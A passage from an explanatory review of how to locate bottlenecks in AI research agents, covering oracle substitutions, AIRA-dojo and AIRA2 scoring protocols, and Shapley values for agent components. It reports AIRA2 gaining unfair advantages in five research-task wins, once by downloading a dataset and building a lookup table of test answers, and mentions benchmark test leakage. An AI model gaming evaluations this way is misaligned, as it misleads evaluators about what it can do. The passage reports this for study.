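No attempt passed with either prompt. The agents' own plans differed clearly from the scientists'. Only the first and last stages appeared in every attempt, and the agents merged the others or replaced them with cruder methods. The attempt that merged the most stages scored worst, with one correct line, but an attempt that stayed close to the scientists' division could also fail if it took a poor shortcut in an important stage. Horstmann and colleagues infer that the agents' main difficulty was implementing the stages rather than working out what they should be.

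The failures they describe fit this. In one attempt with the short prompt, Claude Code stopped a training run after 11 minutes because it believed the run had been going for more than seven hours. It had mistaken the total time used by all the processor cores for elapsed time, an error that a better plan wouldn't have prevented.

But the comparison is not a clean substitution, because the long prompt included a plan and also required files in a fixed format from every stage. These files had to include 16 movement features, only one of which the final test uses directly. The format errors and simplified models described above all come from attempts with this prompt. The plan may have helped while the extra requirements did harm, leaving the score about the same. A fairer test would add only a one-page list of the stages to the short prompt.

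We also can't tell much from the equal scores about how good the agents' own plans were. As with gold ideas in the two-stage project, even a perfect plan barely improves the score if the agent can hardly ever carry it out. Implementation was certainly failing here, since even the separate attempts at tracking and gait segmentation never passed. Implementation is therefore the first thing to repair, but the plans might be the next obstacle.

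In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) supplied the plan in a much simpler experiment, without the extra demands. They gave language models a list of common words, each with a number attached. In every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, which required no plan of its own and no outside knowledge. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If every step were equally reliable, that would mean an accuracy of about 95% per step.

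The accuracy of single steps also fell as the task went on, and Sinha and colleagues separated two causes, much as in the fly experiment. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Then they replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. When they inserted wrong answers instead, accuracy fell further, so earlier mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones.

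Models that reason at length before answering did not show this second effect and lasted far longer, with GPT-5 completing more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Losing count is therefore unlikely to explain what went wrong with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the fly videos. Adding numbers also has an obvious right answer at every step, whereas the agents' worst stage required them to decide for themselves what a good result looked like.

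### Three attempts at one analysis

With only three attempts per agent, small differences are weak evidence. All six scripts failed the final stage with gold tracking, but that would happen about 5% of the time even if the true success rate were 39%. The ten lines within a script also provide less evidence than ten separate attempts would, because the same code analyses all of them. The jump from 26 to 53 correct lines is large enough to be convincing despite these limits, but the differences between the agents and between the two prompts are too small.

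A related study from the same research institute suggests that the ranking of two agents can depend on which analysis they are tested on. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, asked the same two agents to convert data from eight studies of mouse brain activity into a common format, giving each agent three attempts per dataset. Overall, Claude Code passed every automatic check in 5 of 24 attempts and Codex in 6. But on one dataset Codex passed all three times and Claude Code never did. On another, Claude Code passed twice and Codex once.

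As in the fly analysis, most individual steps went well, but complete successes were rare. One of the two human evaluators found fault with 159 of 1,236 decisions, or 13%. Repeated attempts also differed a lot. For about 5% of the steps, the same agent matched the reference solution in one attempt and got the step wrong in another.

Longer prompts helped on the mouse data but not on the fly data. For the mouse data, Zhang and Branson tested a minimal prompt against longer ones that made the agent record what it had learned about the data, compare the paper with the code and try a small sample first. The longer prompts significantly raised the scores, which came from AI judges that had the reference solutions. The results may differ because the longer mouse prompts added checks, while the longer fly prompt added a plan and more files to deliver. The fly analysis may also have been too hard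 for any prompt to make a visible difference.

Newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, also raised the scores on the mouse data. The best combination of model and prompt averaged 91%, though some of its attempts still contained errors that spoiled the converted dataset. The substitutions in the fly analysis used older models, so a newer agent that could track the flies or segment their steps might have a different bottleneck.

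## Perfect selection among finished solutions: AIRA-dojo and AIRA2

In the fly analysis, agents often submitted a worse body tracker than one they had already made. An experimenter can measure how much such choices hurt performance by scoring every solution the agent produced and submitting the best one. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, did this for agents that enter machine learning competitions. They attributed the result to the agents overfitting their validation data, but a later experiment by many of the same researchers at Meta suggested a different cause.

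### How an agent picks its submission

The competitions come from OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The agent receives labelled training data and unlabelled test data, and submits predictions for the test data. It wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human teams, which for bronze means the top 10% to 40%, depending on the size of the competition. Toledo and colleagues used 22 mostly easy competitions and gave each attempt 24 hours and one graphics processor (GPU).

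The AIRA-dojo software treats the agent's work as a search through possible scripts. An *operator* is a prompted call to the language model that writes a new script, fixes a bug, improves a working script or merges two scripts. A *search policy* uses the scripts' validation scores to decide which ones to work on next. Each script trains a model and calculates its validation score by five-fold cross-validation. It divides the training data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. When time runs out, the agent submits the script with the highest validation score.

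Toledo and colleagues first compared policies and operators, starting from AIDE, the leading agent at the time. AIDE has a greedy policy, which means it always works on the script with the best score. They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to less promising scripts, and evolutionary search, which keeps a population of scripts and combines them. With AIDE's operators, neither had an advantage over the greedy policy. New operators with the same greedy policy raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%, and tree search with the new operators reached about 47%. Toledo and colleagues concluded that AIDE's operators had been the bottleneck.

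AIDE had limitations besides its operators. When Toledo and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's o1-preview in their own software environment, its medal rate was 45.9%, compared with the 35.2% reported earlier, a larger gain than the new operators produced. The small advantage of tree search may not generalize. In *FML-bench*, where all agents used the same model and code editor, the tree-search agent from AIRA-dojo came last, while a simple greedy agent almost matched the winner.

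### Choosing by the hidden test score

Toledo and colleagues ran the oracle experiment under two conditions. In the first, the agent searched as usual and the hidden test scores only determined which finished script to submit, which is an oracle substitution for the selection stage. In the second, the test scores also guided the search.

Perfect selection alone raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. The table shows the gain from using test scores throughout and how much of that gain came from the final choice.

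| Agent | Gain from test scores throughout | Share recovered by final selection alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, new operators | 9.4 points | All |
| Evolutionary search, new operators | 12.4 points | All |
| Greedy search, new operators | 15.0 points | More than 60% |
| Greedy search, AIDE's operators | 16.6 points | More than 60% |

With tree search and evolutionary search, the validation scores were evidently good enough to lead the agent to medal-winning scripts, and the agent lost points when it chose among its finished scripts. The greedy agents also lost up to about 6 points during the search. A greedy policy develops only the highest-scoring script, so one misleading score can divert all later work.

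The validation scores were still informative at the end of the search. When Toledo and colleagues counted only the best of the three scripts with the highest validation scores, performance rose by about 10%. So the best scripts tended to rank near the top, but the agent couldn't identify which of the top few to submit.

### Two explanations for the same gap

Toledo and colleagues describe the problem as systematic overfitting. An agent that compares many scripts on the same validation data tends to pick one that happens to suit those examples. The runs seemed to fit this explanation. Over 24 hours, AIDE's validation scores kept improving while its real medal rate levelled off and dipped slightly. In a 90-hour experiment, the agent with tree search and the new operators got worse after about 50 hours. The greedy agent with the same operators reached a medal rate of about 53% before it also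 declined. Both agents' validation scores rose throughout.

But a growing gap between validation and test scores could come from either overfitting or unreliable scoring. Suppose all the scripts are equally good and their validation scores differ only by random error. The highest of 10 scores will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. The gap grows as the search produces more scripts, whether the error comes from reusing the same examples or from each script splitting the data differently.

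If every score had the same amount of random error, that error alone would not cause an actual decline, because higher-scoring scripts would still tend to be better. Rare but severe scoring errors are enough to cause one. Suppose one script in a hundred has a bug that gives it a perfect validation score, although its predictions are worthless. A search that produces 20 scripts has an 18% chance of including such a script, and a search that produces 200 has an 87% chance. If the search includes one, the agent will submit it.

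*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of such a bug. The contest was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether the person would call it a tie. An agent's script stored the three outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned an error of zero, a perfect result, for any predictions, so the search treated this unremarkable script as the best it had found.

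### Fixed splits and outside scoring

Hambardzumyan and colleagues designed an evaluation protocol to find out whether overfitting or unreliable scoring was to blame. It works as follows:

1. Before the search, the experimenters randomly divide the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every script in every run uses the same division.
2. The agent receives the labels for the training data only.
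3. When the agent finishes a script, a separate program runs it and scores its predictions on the search data. The agent sees the score but not the labels.
4. The search policy uses these scores to choose which scripts to develop.
5. After the search, the program picks the script with the best score on the last 10%, which has played no part until then.
6. The experimenters grade that script's predictions on the test data, without retraining it on the 20% they held back.

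They tested the protocol with a new agent, AIRA2, which runs on Gemini 3.0 Pro and uses evolutionary search on eight GPUs. For comparison, they also ran it with the old method, in which scripts split the data and report their own scores. The tests covered 30 contests, many harder than those in Toledo and colleagues' experiment, with three runs of each. The table gives the average percentile rank, roughly the percentage of human entries that the agent beat.

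| Scoring method | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden and external | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The text of *AIRA2* reports gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72 hours, which are smaller than its main results table implies. The mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion, since the gain is large either way.

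With self-reported scores, the agent made no progress between 24 and 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe its performance as peaking and then degrading, but the half-point drop in the table is far too small to distinguish from chance, and its medal rate rose by a point. With the new protocol, the agent kept improving for the full 72 hours.

The most direct test of overfitting compares two ways of making the final choice: by the score on the search data, or by the score on the unseen 10%. The two methods gave nearly the same results, and performance rose steadily with both. If the search had overfitted the search data, choosing by the score on those data should have given increasingly poor results as the run went on, and choosing by the unseen 10% should have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy and inconsistent evaluation had caused the earlier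 decline, but they don't rule out real overfitting in longer searches.

AIRA2 also repeated the oracle substitution. With the new protocol, choosing by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72. These gains can't be compared directly with the 9 to 13 points in Toledo and colleagues' experiment, which are differences in medal rate for a different agent on different contests, but they show that better selection could have improved the results only a little.

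### What the second experiment leaves mixed together

Toledo and colleagues' oracle measured how much the agents lost at selection. That loss could have come from overfitting, lucky splits or bugs in the scoring code, which need different repairs. A team that blamed overfitting might have set aside more validation data, but that would not have helped with the chatbot contest, where the script computed an error of zero on any data. Unreliable scoring can look like a weakness of the agent, as it did with SciCode's defective tests. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes the gap between validation and test scores as something that can misdirect a search, which is true whatever causes the gap.

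The new protocol doesn't fully separate the causes either, because it fixes the splits, scores the scripts externally and hides the labels all at once. Hiding the labels may itself have prevented some overfitting, since under the old method a script could adjust its settings on the same examples it used to score itself. The comparison between seen and unseen data can't detect this, because both sets of labels were hidden. A run with fixed splits but self-reported scores would show how much the inconsistent splits mattered. Another run with fixed splits and external scoring but visible labels would show whether hiding the labels helps.

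It is also unclear how much of the 15-point gain at 24 hours comes from a better search and how much from a better final choice. Toledo and colleagues found that, for evolutionary search, correct scores during the search added nothing once the final choice was perfect. An experimenter could test whether this holds for AIRA2 by letting it search with self-reported scores and then using the hidden scores to choose among the finished scripts, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues report no such run.

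### An oracle that nobody can build

A research agent can't choose among its finished solutions by test score, because computing that score requires the answers it is supposed to predict. An agent without a proven idea can run experiments to find one, but it can't legitimately obtain the test labels. The gain from perfect selection is therefore an upper bound on the gain from a better selection method.

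The bound can be far too high because the oracle also benefits from luck in the test data. Suppose an agent has five equally good scripts, each with an independent 20% chance of reaching the medal threshold on the test set. Any selection method without access to the test scores wins a medal 20% of the time. The oracle wins one whenever at least one script reaches the threshold, which happens 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time. The measured headroom is 47 points, but a method without the test scores could gain none of it. In practice, the scripts' scores tend to rise and fall together because they all predict the same examples, so the effect is smaller.

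An experimenter could remove much of this luck by choosing the script with half of the test data and grading it on the other half. The gain would then measure what a large, reliable validation set could achieve. AIRA2 already chooses its final script in a similar way, but with only a tenth of the labelled data. Its remaining 4 points therefore include the luck of the test set and the errors of a fairly small validation set.

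On a public benchmark, an agent that has access to test scores is cheating, even if nobody intended it. The leaderboard for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* has a column for known leakage, which flags Disarray, a system that won medals in 77.8% of attempts across all 75 contests. In *Pro2 Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) leave out submissions that used feedback from the test set. They also score scripts outside the agent's workspace and hide the validation labels. In their comparison, their own agent and AIBuildAI-2 share the best medal rate within 24 hours, 70.7%. Their agent reached 76.0% with 48 hours, but it had only one run at each time limit and the difference is four contests. In the benchmark's early results, AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of attempts.

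Hiding the test labels from an agent does little to protect them if the answers are online. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found that five of the 11 wins involved unfair advantages. On a task that asked questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the public dataset, extracted the test answers and put them in a lookup table. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78.

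### Gains that change with the running time

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also removed parts of AIRA2 one at a time. Its operators are small agents that can run code and fix errors over many steps. One variant replaced them with single calls to the language model. In another, eight GPUs produced scripts without building on earlier ones. A third variant used one GPU instead of eight. The table shows how many percentile points the full system gained over each variant, calculated from the main results.

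| What the full system adds | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step operators | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Eight GPUs instead of one | 18.6 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| Evolutionary search | 5.2 | 7.8 | 10.8 |
| Fixed, hidden and external scoring | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

Better operators improved results less than half as much at 72 hours as at 3 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues explain that a simple operator makes a single call, which can't fix its own errors, but the search passes error messages on to later calls, so the simple operators nearly catch up given enough time. An engineer who tested operators in three-hour runs would therefore overestimate how much better ones would help in a three-day project.

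Part of this decline comes from the scale, since there is less room to improve at higher ranks. As a share of the remaining distance to a perfect rank, the gain from the multi-step operators fell more gently, from 12% at 3 hours to 10% at 24 hours and 9% at 72 hours. The differences are also small compared with the published standard errors of about 3.5 points for each average. Those errors include variation between contests, which a comparison on the same contests would partly remove, but the trend for operators is still weak evidence.

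The gain from evolutionary search is stronger evidence that a bottleneck can depend on the time available. It doubled between 3 and 72 hours, even though there was less room to improve at 72 hours. Independent attempts produce good scripts quickly and then level off because each one starts from nothing, while evolutionary search can keep refining what it has found. Its gain was about the same as that from better operators at 3 hours, and nearly five times as large at 72 hours. The largest gain came from the extra GPUs at 3 hours and from reliable scoring at 72 hours.

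A good search policy may also need reliable scoring to be worthwhile. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that noisy scores could have hidden the benefits of tree search and evolution when Toledo and colleagues tested them with AIDE's operators. If so, the two improvements would interact positively. Measuring that interaction would require another variant of AIRA2 with neither evolutionary search nor the new scoring.

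The gain from perfect selection probably also depends on running time. Toledo and colleagues measured it after 24 hours, but the gap between their agents' validation and test results kept widening in the 90-hour runs, so perfect selection would probably have helped more there. With AIRA2's scoring, the gain stayed at about 4 points or slightly less from 24 to 72 hours.

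## Testing every combination of components: Shapley values for agents

Correcting one stage at a time and adding corrections in a fixed order can lead to different conclusions about which stage matters most. In the two-stage project, gold code alone adds 0.27 and gold ideas alone add 0.07. But if the code is corrected first, gold ideas then add 0.70, far more than the code's 0.27. If the ideas are corrected first, gold code then adds 0.90. A team can repair its stages in any order, so there is no strong reason to prefer the pipeline order that ceiling analysis uses.

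### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value* of a stage is the average rise in the score when that stage becomes gold, taken over every order in which the stages could become gold. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for dividing the winnings of a group of players who cooperate. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For *n* stages the formula is:

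φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of stages that leaves out stage *i*, including the empty set. |S| is the number of stages in the set, and v(S) is the end-to-end score when only those stages are gold. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the stages in S, and no others, come before stage *i*. The second bracket is the change in score when stage *i* is made gold too.

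With two stages there are two orders, so each rise has a weight of one half:

- ideas: ½ × 0.07 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.385
- code: ½ × 0.27 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.585

The two values add up to 0.97, the whole gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Shapley values always add up this way. Two stages that have the same effect in every combination get the same value, and a stage that never changes the score gets zero.

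Each stage's Shapley value also equals its own headroom plus half of the interaction, which is 0.63. So with two stages, the Shapley values always rank the stages in the same order as their separate headrooms. With three or more, the rankings can differ. Suppose perfect selection adds 10 points to an agent's score whatever the other stages do, while gold ideas and gold code add nothing separately but 60 points together. The Shapley values are then 30 for ideas, 30 for code and 10 for selection, although selection is the only stage with any headroom on its own.

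The values also depend on how the experimenter divides up the work. Suppose the experimenter splits the code stage in two, writing the code (reliability 0.5) and setting its parameters (reliability 0.2), which together still succeed 10% of the time. The value of ideas then falls from 0.385 to 0.338, although the agent is the same. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in explaining a model's predictions, where counting a duplicate input as a separate one changes every input's share.

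### Swapping the model behind each module

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, first applied Shapley values to the modules of a language-model agent. Their agent has four modules, each a separate call to a language model. Planning breaks the task into steps, reasoning analyzes the current situation, action chooses the next command, and reflection looks for the cause of mistakes.

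By default, the small model Llama 3 8B runs all four modules. The experimenters replaced it with a test model, which was stronger or different, in every combination of modules, giving 16 agents per test model. They tested nine models on seven kinds of task, from online shopping to formal proofs. The table shows results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on five of these kinds of task. The middle columns are Shapley values in percentage points, and the robot scores are rewards rather than success rates.

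| Task | All Llama | Planning | Reasoning | Action | Reflection | All Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 18.0% | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 83.4% |
| Formal proofs | 5.5% | 1.2 | 5.7 | 66.0 | 6.9 | 85.3% |
| Operating system | 1.0% | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 60.8% |
| Robot cooperation | 8.9% | 11.4 | 38.8 | 31.9 | 1.7 | 92.6% |
| Online shopping | 26.3% | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 | 32.4% |

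The most valuable module changes with the task. The action module accounts for most of the gain in maths and proofs, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the need for exact steps. The reasoning module matters most in operating system tasks, where the agent learns much of what it needs only as it works.

Reflection has a Shapley value of less than 7 points for every test model on every task. The value only measures how much better the test model reflects than Llama does, so a low value doesn't show that reflection is unimportant. Yang and colleagues suspect that a model often can't find the cause of its own errors without outside information. If neither model can, swapping one for the other won't help, but a module that could find the errors might help a lot.

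The algebra problems show how much the order of replacing modules can matter. The all-Llama agent solved 21.6% of them. Using Claude for planning lowered this to 18.4%, although the paper's text calls the change an improvement. Using Claude for action as well raised the score to 63.2%, and adding reasoning raised it to 78.0%. The initial drop is only 8 problems out of 250, so it could be chance, but better plans clearly brought no large gain while Llama was still carrying them out.

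Yang and colleagues also used the Shapley values to choose a mix of models for each task. The mix beat the best single model on four of the seven tasks, including shopping (43.3% against 37.5%), and tied on two. On maths, it scored 83.8%, against 86.6% for Qwen2.5 32B in all four modules. Evidently, a module with a high average over combinations with Llama may not work well with the other modules in the mix, which is another example of the entanglement problem.

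### Adding and removing five components

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Here each component is either present or absent, and all five are mostly text in the agent's prompt. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, again a small model, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how well their words match the correct answer. GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

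| Component | Shapley value, HotpotQA | Shapley value, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Tool use dominates on both benchmarks, partly because the tool-use component includes the command for submitting an answer. Agents without that component had no proper way to answer and scored close to zero.

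Planning has a negative Shapley value on HotpotQA, with a 95% interval from −0.055 to −0.003. Adding it lowered the score in 15 of 16 combinations, by amounts ranging from 0.080 when Liu added it to tool use alone to almost nothing when the other four components were present. The exception was the combination of tool use, memory and reasoning, where adding planning raised the score by 0.027. Some of this variation is probably noise, because the full comparison ran each of the 32 combinations only once. When Liu repeated selected combinations with ten random seeds, adding planning to tool use lowered the score by only 0.011 on average.

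On GSM8K, the best agent had three components (tool use, reasoning and reflection) and scored 0.43, with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.53. The agent with all five scored 0.24, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.32. The intervals don't overlap, but the comparison is biased toward the best agent because Liu picked it after seeing all 32 scores. The same bias showed up on HotpotQA, where the agent with only tool use had the top score, 0.284, but averaged 0.233 over the ten seeds. It still beat the full agent's 0.177 there, so using all five components seemed to hurt this model's performance.

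The interference between components was weaker in larger models. With Llama 3.1 70B, the full agent scored about the same as tool use alone on HotpotQA, though the best combination still scored higher. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and the full agent 0.398. The interference is therefore a finding about small models on short tasks, which is not a good reason to expect it in the agents of late 2026.

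Yang and colleagues swapped one imperfect model for another, and Liu added and removed parts of a prompt. Their Shapley values divide up the gain from a better model or a longer prompt. Because neither study used an oracle or ran its agents on research projects, these values do not estimate how much a research agent would gain from a perfect stage.

### What the full design would cost for a research agent

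Five stages have 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so testing each combination three times on 20 tasks takes 32 × 20 × 3 = 1,920 runs. If each run takes 24 hours on one GPU, as in Toledo and colleagues' experiments, the total is more than five years of GPU time. A sixth stage would double that. Testing 32 combinations was practical for Liu because the agent could take at most four steps per question.

The extra runs improve precision because every run contributes to all five values. If success rates are near one half and the runs are independent, each Shapley value has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with about 9 points for the headroom of a single stage with 60 runs on each side.

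Testing every combination also takes a lot of work from the oracle, which is easier to overlook. In 26 of the 32 conditions, a gold stage comes after one that the agent did itself. To combine the agent's own idea with gold code, for instance, someone has to write new code, because the reference solution implements a different idea. Participants in Si and colleagues' study needed roughly 100 hours to carry out one idea, so human experts could hardly do this for hundreds of runs.

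Cheaper designs leave out some of the conditions. The numbers below assume the same five stages, tasks and repeats.

| Design | Conditions | Runs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage at a time | 6 | 360 | All interactions |
| All-but-one | 6 | 360 | Gains from the agent's present state |
| Single stages and pairs | 16 | 960 | Interactions among three or more stages |
| Ten random orders | about 24 | about 1,440 | Exact values |
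| Every combination | 32 | 1,920 | |

Testing only pairs instead of every combination can miss a lot when many stages are weak. Suppose five independent stages each work half the time. The baseline is 1/32, or about 3%, and the score doubles with each gold stage until it reaches 100%. Adding the baseline, the five headrooms and the ten pairwise interactions gives a predicted score of only 50% with all five stages gold. The other 50 points come from interactions among three or more stages.

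The all-but-one design needs few runs and is easy to interpret. In the two-stage project it gives a loss of 0.70 for the agent's ideas and 0.90 for its code, each measured with the other stage gold. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, recommend a version of this approach over Shapley values for the related problem of measuring how much each input variable matters to a statistical model. They warn that it assigns no importance to a variable that another one duplicates. Stages can overlap in the same way. If a careful programmer and a careful reviewer would each catch the same bugs, making only one of them imperfect causes no loss, so both look unimportant.

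Sampling means drawing some orders at random, making the stages gold one at a time in each order, and averaging the rises for each stage. It saves little with five stages, because ten random orders already pass through about three quarters of the combinations. It saves more in longer pipelines. Ten stages have 1,024 combinations, and 20 random orders would need at most 182 of them. However, sampling gives only an estimate, which depends on the orders drawn, and a less complete picture of which stages interact. Most existing estimators also assume that each test takes little compute. *SkillShapley* (2026) develops a sampling method for valuing the individual steps in an agent's written instructions, where testing a combination also means running the agent again.

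*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing every combination of components when the budget allows, but says one-factor comparisons are usually enough to find the first claim about a component that the evidence doesn't support. That seems about right for a research agent with expensive runs, as long as nobody reads the separate gains as shares of the total.

### Credit and the next repair

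A team that can repair one stage wants to know how much the repair would raise the agent's current score. Even exact Shapley values may not measure this, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the effect of a specific change is only one of the terms in the average. With five stages, the gain from the present state has a weight of one fifth, and the remaining weight goes to gains in agents the team doesn't have.

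Gold ideas add 0.385 to the two-stage agent's score on average, but they don't add that amount with either its present code or gold code. In the three-stage example, a team following the Shapley values would repair ideas or code, where a single repair gains nothing, instead of selection, where it gains 10 points. A team with time for two repairs should choose ideas and code, but it would learn this from the joint score, not the average.

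In Liu's results on HotpotQA, planning has a Shapley value of −0.029, so a developer who runs the agent with all five components might remove it. Doing so raises the score from 0.210 to 0.213, about a tenth of the gain the Shapley value suggests. The Shapley value is an average over many comparisons, and half of them involve agents without tools, which could barely submit an answer. Verdinelli and Wasserman object to Shapley values on similar grounds, asking why anyone should care how a variable behaves in models that predict badly. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses toy examples to argue that the axioms that make Shapley values a fair way to share credit can work against choosing which features to include.

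The average is still useful for assigning credit, for instance when dividing credit for a finished improvement among the teams that worked on it. It could also help with a long-term budget if the team expects to repair every stage but doesn't know the order. If every order is equally likely, a stage's Shapley value is the expected gain from repairing it.

To choose the next repair, it makes more sense to measure each stage's headroom, repair one, and measure again. Liu calls this step-by-step selection unreliable and reports that on GSM8K it gets stuck at tool use alone, but the published scores contradict the GSM8K claim. Tool use alone scores 0.22, adding reflection raises the score to 0.33, and adding reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best result of all 32 combinations. The procedure does get stuck when two stages need repair together, as ideas and code do in the three-stage example once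 selection is perfect. If no single correction helps, the experimenter has to try pairs, which takes ten more conditions for five stages.
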